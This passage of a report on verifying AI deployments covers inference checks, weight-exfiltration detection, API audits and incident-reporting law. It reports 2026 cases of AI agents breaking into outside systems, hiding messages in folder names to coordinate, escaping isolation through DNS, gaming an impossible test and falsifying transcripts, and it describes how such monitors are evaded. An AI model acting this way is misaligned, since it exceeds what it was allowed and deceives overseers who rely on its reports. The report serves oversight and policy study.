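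Suppose "river" has a score of 2.0 and a random number of 0.3, "lake" has 1.5 and 0.9, and "sea" has 0.4 and 0.2. The totals are 2.3, 2.4 and 0.6, so the server should return "lake", which has the highest. If it returns "river" instead, the total is only 0.1 lower, a gap that rounding could explain. If it returns "sea", the gap is 1.8, which rounding is unlikely to explain. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens.

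Honest servers matched the verifier's choice on over 98% of tokens. After 300 tokens, about a page, the method could almost perfectly distinguish honest output from that of a model whose operator had compressed its weights to 4 bits each, a common way to save money. Detecting subtler shortcuts took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because a slightly altered model still matches the verifier's choice more than 95% of the time.

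Checking an answer is three to five times as fast as generating it, because a model can process a finished answer all at once but has to write a new one token by token. Checking 1% of requests this way would therefore take about 0.2–0.3% of the computation that the service uses.

The results were weaker when the verifier's hardware differed from the operator's. In that case, with one of the three models that Karvonen and colleagues tested, the method missed a small change in the setting that controls randomness. One legitimate software package also produced gaps as large as those from a cost-cutting shortcut, so someone has to decide which software counts as legitimate before the results can be interpreted.

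An operator can provide more evidence by saving fingerprints of the model's activations, the intermediate values it calculates for each token. *TOPLOC* (2025) stores the fingerprints in 8 bytes per token, compared with 8,192 bytes for the raw values. Karvonen and colleagues' own version detected 4-bit compression from two tokens. But a dishonest operator could write any text, run the declared model over it afterwards and save valid fingerprints, so they are poor evidence against deception. They are still good evidence against cost-cutting, because running the declared model afterwards saves the operator no money.

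### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

Re-running requests can also help detect the leak that remained in the network-tap design, in which someone who controls a server hides the model's weights in its choice of tokens. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) limit this leak by accepting only tokens that an honest server could plausibly have produced, allowing for rounding differences. On a 30-billion-parameter model, they estimate that the check reduces a thief's capacity to smuggle out data to less than 0.5% of the original, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days.

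A small random sample of messages can be enough to monitor for large-scale data theft. A service that sends 1 TB of text a day in 2 KB messages sends 500 million messages a day. If 1% of them carry hidden data, a random sample of 100,000 will include about 1,000 of those.

This all depends on a log that nobody can alter, a sample that the thief can't predict and a server with no other way to send data out. A company guarding against hackers or a disloyal employee might meet these conditions. Under a treaty, the operator may be the one cheating, so the log would have to come from something like the network tap that Cankaya and colleagues designed.

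The false-alarm rate is uncertain. The abstract of Rinberg and colleagues' paper puts it below 1%, while the list of contributions gives 0.01%. If the rate applies to each token, a 500-token answer would set off about five false alarms at 1%, and one answer in 20 would set off a false alarm at 0.01%.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that between 41% and 87% of honest answers, depending on the model, contained at least one mismatch. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine suspicious tokens, so the later paper tested an alarm that goes off at the first token in Rinberg and colleagues' most serious category. The alarm flagged at least 98% of honest streams of 250 answers and never flagged a thief who didn't know the seed.

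Their replacement combines evidence across answers, much like the anytime-valid test for power meters:

1. Use 125 honest answers to set seven thresholds for the size of a gap.
2. Use another 125 to estimate how often an honest answer has a mismatch above each threshold, with an allowance for the small sample.
3. Keep a running total for each threshold, starting at 1. Raise it when a new answer has such a mismatch and lower it when it doesn't, once these mismatches have become more common than expected.
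4. Raise the alarm when the average of the seven totals reaches 200.

The chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, if the prompts and server software stay similar to those used to set up the test. The test caught the thief who did not know the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knows the seed can hide data only where two tokens are nearly tied, which is where honest mismatches also occur. The table shows how often the test caught this thief within 250 answers, with the hidden bits per token in brackets.

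| Model | Slowest theft | Medium | Fastest theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% (0.007) | 46% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% (0.010) | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% (0.010) | 0% (0.024) | 2% (0.046) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |

The last two models use only some of their weights for each token. Their honest answers had more large gaps, which made the thief harder to detect, but four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

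Whether a leak of 0.03 bits per token is tolerable depends on how much text the system sends and how large the secret is. If every answer carried hidden data, at about 4 bytes of text per token, the service that sends 1 TB of text a day would take almost three years to leak a 1 TB model. The 200,000-chip cluster in Cankaya and colleagues' estimate sends many more tokens and would take about eight days. A 256-bit password key would leak in about 8,500 tokens on either system.

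### Checking without the weights

To re-run requests, the verifier needs a copy of the model, which the developer may refuse to hand over. Cryptography lets an operator prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the weights, but the proofs are very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, or more than 18 days for a 2,000-token answer.

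*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires proofs for only a few requests. The operator commits to a model in advance and records the model's token scores as it answers. An auditor sends requests that look like any other user's and later demands proof of how far the recorded scores differ from those of the declared model at full precision. The formula for the number of chips to inspect also gives the number of audits. If 10% of answers are dishonest and an audit detects a dishonest answer only 1% of the time, a 95% chance of detection takes about 3,000 audits. The prototype slowed the service by around 1%.

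Guo and colleagues assume that a company cheats to save money, so 10% is a reasonable guess for the share of requests it misdirects. A state that wanted to serve a forbidden model to its own military might misdirect only 0.1% of requests, and by the same formula the auditor would then need 300,000 audits. The auditor's requests would also not reveal the forbidden model if it answered only certain accounts.

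Checks that take less computation may reduce the need for sampling. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports adding 0.97% to the time of a ten-second response for the operator and 0.12% for the verifier, using a 13-billion-parameter model, which is far smaller than frontier models.

### Testing through the public interface

An outsider can buy access to a service and study its answers without the provider's cooperation. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) framed this as a statistical comparison between text from the service and text from a trusted copy of the model. But honest services also differ from the trusted copy, because they choose their own randomness settings and add hidden instructions, usually without saying so.

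*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for a service that answers some requests with a cheaper model. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and then:

1. measures how surprising each answer is to a trusted copy of the advertised model, compared with what that model would typically write
2. adjusts the randomness setting of the trusted copy until the scores average out at about zero, which absorbs most honest differences, since these affect all the answers together
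3. counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising
4. flags the service if the count is higher than honest settings would normally produce.

If the service swaps 10% of its answers, about 20 of the 200 will come from the cheaper model. The test had at least a 69% chance of detecting this in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and settings. Adapted versions of two older tests, including the one from *Model Equality Testing*, never detected it in the main comparison. The audit costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes two to eight minutes on one chip.

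The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model at the same size. Depending on the settings and on who hosted the old model, the chance of detection was 69%, 42%, 33% or zero. In the last case, the test caught only 7% of services even when they took a quarter of their answers from the old model. An operator that replaced a tested model with a slightly different, untested version would probably also be hard to catch, because the two versions would be so similar.

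Among 26 real services that appeared to be honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9% per audit. At that rate, monthly audits would wrongly flag a service about four times in five years. The auditor also needs the advertised model's weights, so independent auditors cannot test most leading commercial models.

An auditor can detect a change to a deployed model without access to its weights. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues do this in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) by finding prompts on which two possible first tokens tie for most likely. With the randomness setting at its lowest, tiny rounding differences decide which token the model returns, so both turn up when the auditor repeats the prompt. Even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, so that only one of the two appears.

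Each check uses five such prompts, three times each. If the model hasn't changed and picks each of two tokens half the time, all three answers to one prompt will agree 25% of the time. This will happen for all five prompts only 0.1% of the time (0.25^5). Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests to a different model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year per service.

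Such checks would also be useful to developers. Chauvin and colleagues mention faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to one of its models and went unnoticed for weeks. But the method shows only that something has changed since the first check. It can't identify the new model or detect a swap the operator made before the checks began.

A dishonest operator can also try to recognise the test. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which examines companies that resell access to models, warns that a reseller may spot an auditor's questions and send only those to the advertised model. Chauvin and colleagues' prompts are vulnerable to this because they are very short, look random and repeat every day. The prompts in *API-TAIL* come from real conversations, code and mathematics, and would be harder to pick out.

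### Sampling what people do with the model

A verifier who confirms that the declared model answered every request still doesn't know what the requests were for. To find out, someone has to examine the conversations, but privacy limits how they can do so. As a compromise, the developer can have a model write a short description of each sampled conversation, leaving out names and details. Software then groups similar descriptions and discards any group below a minimum size. The verifier sees only the names and sizes of the remaining groups.

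Summaries of this kind show broad changes well. If questions about a certain chemical process rise from 0.1% to 0.2% of a service's traffic, a sample of 100,000 conversations will contain about 200 of them instead of 100. Chance alone would normally move the count by about 10.

Random samples often miss rare harm. If one conversation in a million is harmful, a random sample of 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing a harmful one, and a 95% chance would require a sample of about 3 million. The privacy rule makes rare harm even harder to find. With a minimum group size of 50, a topic must make up at least 0.05% of the 100,000 conversations to appear, which is 500 times as common as the harm in this example.

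A sample with no harmful conversations is only weak reassurance. If a sample of 100,000 contains none, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is still about 30 per million. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 3,000 harmful conversations daily.

Screening every conversation automatically before sampling makes harmful ones easier to find. Suppose 100 conversations a day on that service are harmful, and a program flags 80 of them along with 0.1% of the harmless ones. The program would flag about 100,000 conversations, of which fewer than one in 1,000 is harmful. Reviewers would need to read only about 3,700 of these, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding a harmful one. They would not find the 20 that the program missed, even if they read every flagged conversation.

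It also matters whether the verifier samples conversations or accounts. A careful user could split a harmful project into 50 conversations that each look innocent. If the verifier samples one conversation in 1,000, the chance of getting two or more from that project is about 0.1%. Sampling one account in 1,000 gives the same 0.1% chance of picking that user, but the reviewer then sees all 50 conversations together.

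Whichever unit the verifier uses, it should draw the sample itself from a list that the operator committed to beforehand. Otherwise the operator can leave out whatever it doesn't want anyone to see.

### When the model's reasoning becomes harder to read

Developers can see some evidence about a model that customers can't. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the developer can scan this text for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. This evidence can get worse from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

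A decline like this can go unnoticed. Suppose the reasoning used to reveal 80% of a model's attempts to break its rules and now reveals 40%. If the attempts are independent, the chance of missing three in a row rises from 0.8% to about 22%. The number of alarms also halves, which makes the model appear to be behaving better. To tell whether the model has improved or the monitor is missing more, the developer needs to test the monitor on known cases with each new model.

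Outsiders can rarely run that test because, as Guo and colleagues point out, companies such as OpenAI charge customers for the reasoning but hide it from them. Testing may also be getting harder for everyone. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes an open statement by OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam that models are becoming so aware of their situation that it is getting harder to evaluate how they behave when they think nobody is watching. If so, records of real use are better evidence than staged tests, because the model has less reason to think it is being tested.

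### Use inside the company, and the evaluators who might see it

Most of these methods fail when a developer keeps a model for its own staff, because outsiders cannot query the model and the conversations belong to the company. Cankaya and colleagues' network tap would still fingerprint requests that staff send from other company sites, which it treats as outside the cluster. If AI agents work entirely within the cluster, the tap would record only any results that leave it.

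A verifier could look for a mismatch between how much inference a site's chips are doing and how many tokens leave the site. Cankaya and colleagues' estimate implies that each chip produces about 2,000 tokens per second at full capacity. If 10,000 chips were running inference at full capacity but only 5 million tokens per second were leaving the site, three-quarters of the work would be unexplained. The rest could be internal use, but it could also be hidden reasoning, which keeps chips busy without leaving the site, so the developer would have a plausible innocent explanation.

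The most direct remedy is to place outside evaluators inside the company. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced an embedded partnership with the consulting firm Accenture that NPR calls the field's first of this kind. The evaluators are to have access like that of employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he is interested in a similar arrangement.

NPR describes that access as still to come, and "like an employee" leaves its extent unclear, since most employees see only what their own job requires. To monitor internal use, evaluators would need to see which models staff and agents are running, draw their own samples from the logs and report what they find without needing the company's approval.

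According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Evaluators have so far had much less time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with Astra before its release but got four, and cut back its assessment as a result. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. If a company never releases a model, there is no release date around which to schedule an evaluation.

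The independence of evaluators is another problem. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release. METR, a non-profit evaluator, takes no payment from AI companies but has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it, so for now a company that dislikes an evaluator's questions can end the arrangement.

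## How quickly do incidents come to light?

AI agents are models that carry out tasks by running programs and browsing the web. In 2026, they repeatedly accessed computer systems without permission. These incidents show how long it takes in practice to discover that something has gone wrong, although none of the known ones was a hidden training run. In the cases with known dates, discovery took between 15 minutes and nearly eight weeks, even though the developer was examining its own agents and could search its own logs, which gave it more information than an outside verifier would have.

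| Developer and system reached | Event | Developer learned | Those affected told | Made public | First to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | – | – | 30 July | – |
| OpenAI: public file host | April | – | – | 16 September | OpenAI |
| Google: outside systems | May | – | – | September | – |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal, Australia | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 24 September | OpenAI |
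| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI: US government websites | Summer | – | By 26 September | 25 September | – |
| OpenAI: DSEwiki, a German software wiki | – | – | – | 4 September | Outside researchers published first |
| OpenAI: public chatbot | 20 September | Same day | – | By 27 September | OpenAI |

AI developers often disclose incidents months after they happen. OpenAI waited until September 2026 to publish a case from October 2025, in which a model that couldn't find a source uploaded a file to a public host and cited it. Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also reported incidents months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

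Some accounts are still in dispute. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI's agents found keys to Department of Education data but collected only public information. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack into one of the department's websites. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

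### Medicare: 54 days to discovery, 30 more to notice

OpenAI asked an internal model to research public spending on medicines. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, the model tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. There it read program files and settings and wrote a small test file.

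The portal had refused some of the agent's requests, but nobody at Services Australia, which runs the portal, noticed that the agent had found a way around those refusals. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the prime minister said an inquiry would examine why government systems had missed the breach. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* dates the discovery to 11 August, 54 days after the breach.

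Another 30 days passed before OpenAI told the Australian government. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the total as 84 days, counted from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email, so the true interval is closer to 83 days.

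A government that wants early warnings from developers needs someone to receive them. OpenAI sent its warning to a mailbox for public tip-offs, which the agency's staff checked once a day and where they often found hoaxes. They saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

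### Hugging Face: signals that nobody connected

In July, OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit security flaws, with the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they could all fetch software from an internal store called Artifactory. They used it to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several earlier warnings:

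- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced this to a test and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after heavy use had crashed Artifactory, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found.

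Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up a new message board, hiding messages in folder names, and were back on the internet. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response hadn't grasped the significance of the messages. It acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face published a warning on 16 July and informed law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Anthropic's models had refused to analyse the attack logs for Hugging Face's investigation because the logs contained real attack commands, according to Tom's Hardware, so the company used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with openly available weights.

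On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate what its agents were doing on its own network. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had evidence that the other needed, and they made the connection the day they compared it.

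### A fast alarm and a slow stop

Detection was much faster on 20 September, when an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions. The agent was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It found that DNS, the system for looking up internet addresses, could still reach the outside world, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

According to Mediafax, OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alarm about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically, but it didn't. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that this caused confusion about whether staff should stop it, and that they did so about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. Nearly 90% of the time between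 the agent reaching the service and staff stopping the run therefore came after the review began.

Fifteen minutes wasn't typical, either. OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through DNS, and its monitoring had rated some of them as less serious than they were. When an agent didn't get the information it was looking for, reviewers sometimes assumed the attempt had failed, even though its requests had reached an outside service.

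The DSEwiki case came to light through a record that OpenAI didn't control. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Someone had deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the edit history. The day after they published, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode.

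### Reconstructing an attack afterwards

Working out exactly what happened takes longer than finding the culprit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes this work in unusual detail. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They published their findings on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended.

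The three investigators had over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts showing what individual agents did and how they reasoned. To read every transcript in the six days, each investigator would have had to read about 72 a day, and all of them were extremely long. So they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

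The analysis used about $400,000 of API credits (prepaid access to AI models), or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided for free. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the model used for the analysis came from the same family as one of the attackers. This may have weakened the analysis if related models have similar blind spots.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Within hours they had found a way to generate the correct answers, but they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts to see how they got those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

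The same belief led agents to experiment with falsifying their transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. All of these changes were small.

The investigators also had to reconstruct the times of messages, and some communication was missing from their data. They couldn't explain why many agents stopped early on 12 July. "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the others' work, but until their third visit the investigators thought it was a stage of a project.

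OpenAI decided which dates METR could examine, and excluded the incidents in May and its own response. It could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report mentions any important removals. METR admits that when making judgements during drafting, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions.

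### What starts the legal clock

Several laws now require AI companies to report incidents or large training runs. The deadlines differ in length, but the event that starts each one matters more.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, large models | Training passes 10^25 FLOP, or the company learns that it will | 2 weeks |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | No fixed starting point | "Without undue delay" |
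| EU code of practice, serious incidents | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | The company discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company learns of a safety incident | 72 hours |
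| Illinois's SB 315, audits | The audit schedule, not an incident | Depends on the schedule |

If the incident deadlines had applied to OpenAI's notice to Australia, New York's 72 hours would have run out on 14 August, 57 days after the breach. The EU code's five days would have run out after 59 days, and California's 15 days after 69. All three are sooner than the actual 84 days, but even a one-hour deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. Halving the time to discovery would have saved 27 days, as much as cutting the time from discovery to notice from 30 days to three.

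A deadline that runs from discovery can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it chose to search its old logs. If it hadn't, it would have had no deadline to miss. A company with poor monitoring may therefore have a better compliance record than one that searches thoroughly.

The date of discovery isn't always clear either. For the Hugging Face attack, the alert of 19 July and the match of 20 July are both plausible. If the incident also includes the agents' escape from isolation, discovery might date from 27 June, when staff found the message board, or even from May. Companies have an incentive to choose the latest date. A law could limit this by counting from when any employee has good reason to suspect an incident, but this would lead to more reports of harmless faults.

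Many incidents may not be reportable. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns death, injury or catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach exposed aggregate statistics and file names, so it would probably not count. The Hugging Face attack comes closer, because the law also covers some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it and must have materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Reports under SB 53 go to state authorities, so the law would not have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia even if the breach had qualified.

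The EU rules may have a different gap. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the internal research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

### Deadlines that don't wait for discovery

The EU's notification rule for large models depends on the amount of computation, which the company plans in advance. The 10,000-chip run in the running example would pass 10^25 FLOP on about day 29, so the notice would be due within two weeks, by day 43, less than halfway through the run. If the company knew from its plans that the run would pass the threshold, the two weeks would start earlier, perhaps before training began. The verifier still depends on the company's honesty, but it can compare the notice with evidence such as chip purchases and power use. The United States had a similar reporting requirement for runs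 above 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Regular reviews can also limit the time to discovery. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. But a summary covers only what the developer has assessed, so it won't reveal an incident that nobody has noticed.

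An auditor, such as one working under Illinois's SB 315, could find such an incident by searching the logs. If audits were yearly and each took two months, an incident just after one audit could go unreported for 14 months. An auditor who checked only whether the company had followed its written procedures might never find the incident.

A stronger rule could require the developer to search each month's agent logs by the end of the following month and report anything it finds within 15 days. If the search caught it, an incident on the first day of a month would then reach the regulator within about 76 days, only eight days sooner than in the Medicare case. Weekly searches, completed within a week, would cut the limit to 29 days. The regulator could test the searches by asking the developer to add known examples of misbehaviour to the logs, similar to the control tests for a power monitor.

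California may also certify auditors. Its legislature passed SB 813 in August 2026. Stan reports that the bill would require a state agency, by 1 January 2028, to certify organisations that can test frontier models. Certification could make auditors more competent, but they would still need access to the logs.

Federal law has no equivalent duty to report incidents. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act in November to expand incident reporting. The new version would also require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, and would override state laws only where they are weaker. Australia plans its own AI safety law in 2027.

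In the meantime, OpenAI has adopted its own reporting framework. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed deadline. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have counted as complex, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The framework is therefore least strict about the incidents that outsiders most need to know about. OpenAI published the framework and six case reports on 16 September without mentioning the Medicare breach, which it had reported to Australia six days earlier.

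### The incidents that are missing

The disclosed cases are a selected sample, so readers can't infer from them how often agents misbehave or how long discovery usually takes. OpenAI warns that its six reports don't indicate how common such behaviour is. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that the company also described its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". OpenAI accounts for most of the cases in the table, possibly because it had more incidents, searched more, disclosed more or drew closer attention from journalists.

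The sample also leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered yet, which biases it towards short delays. If one incident happened each day for 100 days, and half took 10 days to discover and half took 200, every incident known at the end of the 100 days would have taken 10 days to discover, although the true average is 105. The same bias affects the 2026 record. OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations about its agents' behaviour, and it expects its review of past activity to take several more months. However, long delays are newsworthy, so press reports may overrepresent them compared with incidents that companies found and fixed quickly.

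Comparing two independent searches could give an estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose a developer's review finds 40 incidents and an outside group finds 20, with 10 on both lists. The developer found half of the outside group's incidents. If it also found half of all the others, there were about 80 incidents, 30 of which neither search found. The true number would be higher if both searches tended to find the same conspicuous cases.

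The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. A list like this could serve as the outside search only if it didn't rely on what the companies had disclosed. METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would be allowed to run the models involved and examine their training data.

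## What should follow an uncertain alarm?

When violators are rare, even a good monitor's alarms can be wrong more often than right. In simulations, the power-meter test described earlier caught 87% of well-disguised runs within a day, with a false-alarm risk of at most 0.1%. If one of 1,000 data centres were hiding such a run, a day of testing at every site would produce an average of 0.87 true alarms and, at that maximum risk, about one false alarm (999 × 0.001). An alarm would then be right only about 47% of the time.

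### How much a second signal adds

The same result follows from a formula that also works for any later evidence:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × (detection probability ÷ false-alarm rate)

Before the alarm, the odds that a particular site is the violator are 1 to 999. The alarm multiplies them by 0.87 ÷ 0.001, or 870, which brings them to 0.87 to 1, a probability of 47%. An alarm would be right 90% of the time if ten of the 1,000 sites were cheating, but only 8% of the time if one site in 10,000 were. Nobody knows how common hidden training is, so the 47% is only as reliable as the guess of one violator in 1,000.

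Suppose the verifier has a second, much cruder check, such as a review of network traffic, that detects half of all violations and wrongly flags 5% of honest sites. If its errors are independent of the meter's, a second alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by 10 (0.5 ÷ 0.05) and raises the probability from 47% to 90%. If the second check finds nothing, the probability falls to 31%, which is still too high to ignore.

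A second power meter closer to the chips would add much less. An honest site that processes questions in a regular cycle could set off both meters, because both respond to the same rhythm. If the second meter confirms 90% of true alarms but also 80% of false ones, it multiplies the odds by only 1.1, and the probability rises from 47% to 49%. This could happen even if the second meter's overall false-alarm rate were excellent, because the relevant rate is how often it goes off at honest sites that have already set off the first meter.

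Krawec describes how the IAEA tries to get this kind of independence by comparing three streams of information: what a state reports, what inspectors measure, and everything else, such as news, trade data and tips from other governments. A state that files a false inventory would then also have to distort the inspectors' measurements. But even separate streams can share a source. Two governments may pass on the same defector's story, and a verifier who counts it twice will be too confident.

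When the power-meter test raises no alarm, the chance that a particular site is cheating falls from 0.1% to about 0.013%. This assumes the monitor is working, since one that had failed silently would also raise no alarm.

### From an anomaly to a violation

The IAEA has separate terms for a suspicious observation and a broken rule. The 2001 edition of its glossary defines an anomaly as an unusual condition that might occur if a state were diverting nuclear material, or that prevents inspectors from ruling out diversion. The 2022 edition defines non-compliance as a state's violation of its obligations under its safeguards agreement. Inspectors report what they find, but the agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, decides whether it amounts to non-compliance.

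A steady rhythm in the power draw would be an anomaly at a data centre that has declared only inference. To find a violation, the verifier would have to show that the operator had trained a model it should have declared. A missing log would also be an anomaly, even if nothing else looked wrong, because it stops the verifier from reaching a conclusion.

How sure the verifier has to be depends on what it plans to do. If stopping a forbidden run is worth 20 times what a needless shutdown costs, a shutdown makes sense once the chance of a violation exceeds about 5%. If the two are worth the same, the chance has to exceed 50%. Asking a question costs so little that it makes sense after almost any alarm. The verifier can therefore start with cheap steps and move on to costlier ones if the anomaly remains unexplained:

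| Step | What the verifier asks for | What it can settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | An explanation and a list of jobs | Ordinary faults and known harmless work | Warns the operator |
| Data request | Records to compare with earlier commitments, and samples to re-run | Whether the declared work explains the reading | Undeclared work may have left no record |
| Remote video | A live view of racks the verifier chooses | Missing machines, moved cables, broken seals | Doesn't show what the chips compute |
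| Short-notice inspection | Entry to the site and access to staff | Whether the hardware and the staff's accounts match the explanation | The operator may change jobs before anyone arrives |

Even a polite query gives a dishonest operator time to prepare. Before revealing which reading caused concern, the verifier should make the operator commit to all its logs for, say, the past month. Any false explanation would then have to fit records the operator committed to before it knew which reading was in question.

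The steps also keep the number of inspections manageable. If the verifier restarts the power-meter test every day at 1,000 sites, it will get about 365 false alarms a year. If the query, the data request and the video each clear 80% of the honest sites that reach them, about three of those alarms will end in an inspection. If each clears only 70%, about ten will.

Every step can also clear a guilty operator. If each of the three steps does so 10% of the time, the chance that a violation both sets off an alarm and leads to an inspection falls from 87% to 63%. Inspecting a few cleared sites at random would help the verifier estimate how often the steps clear guilty operators.

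Following up on an alarm also takes time. If the query takes one day, the data three, the video one and the inspection two, the whole sequence takes a week. That is tolerable in a 90-day run but takes up half of a 14-day one, so a verifier working to a deadline like the IAEA's timeliness goals may have to take several steps at once.

An inspection of a suspect site, often called a challenge inspection, also depends on rights the parties have agreed to beforehand. Baker found that nuclear inspectors investigate suspect sites much more often under additional protocols, because such visits are politically much easier. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would allow inspectors to visit the scene of a suspicious event, but the treaty has never entered into force.

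AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes stationing inspectors on site alongside the staff, where they could question employees and check the hardware by hand. Because the inspectors would already be there, the site would get no advance notice of a check. The article claims that this would make unapproved training extremely difficult to hide, but nobody has measured how often such inspectors would catch it.

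### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union also faced the problem of uncertain alarms when they tried to ban nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion from far away but couldn't always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted the right to inspect the sites of ambiguous tremors.

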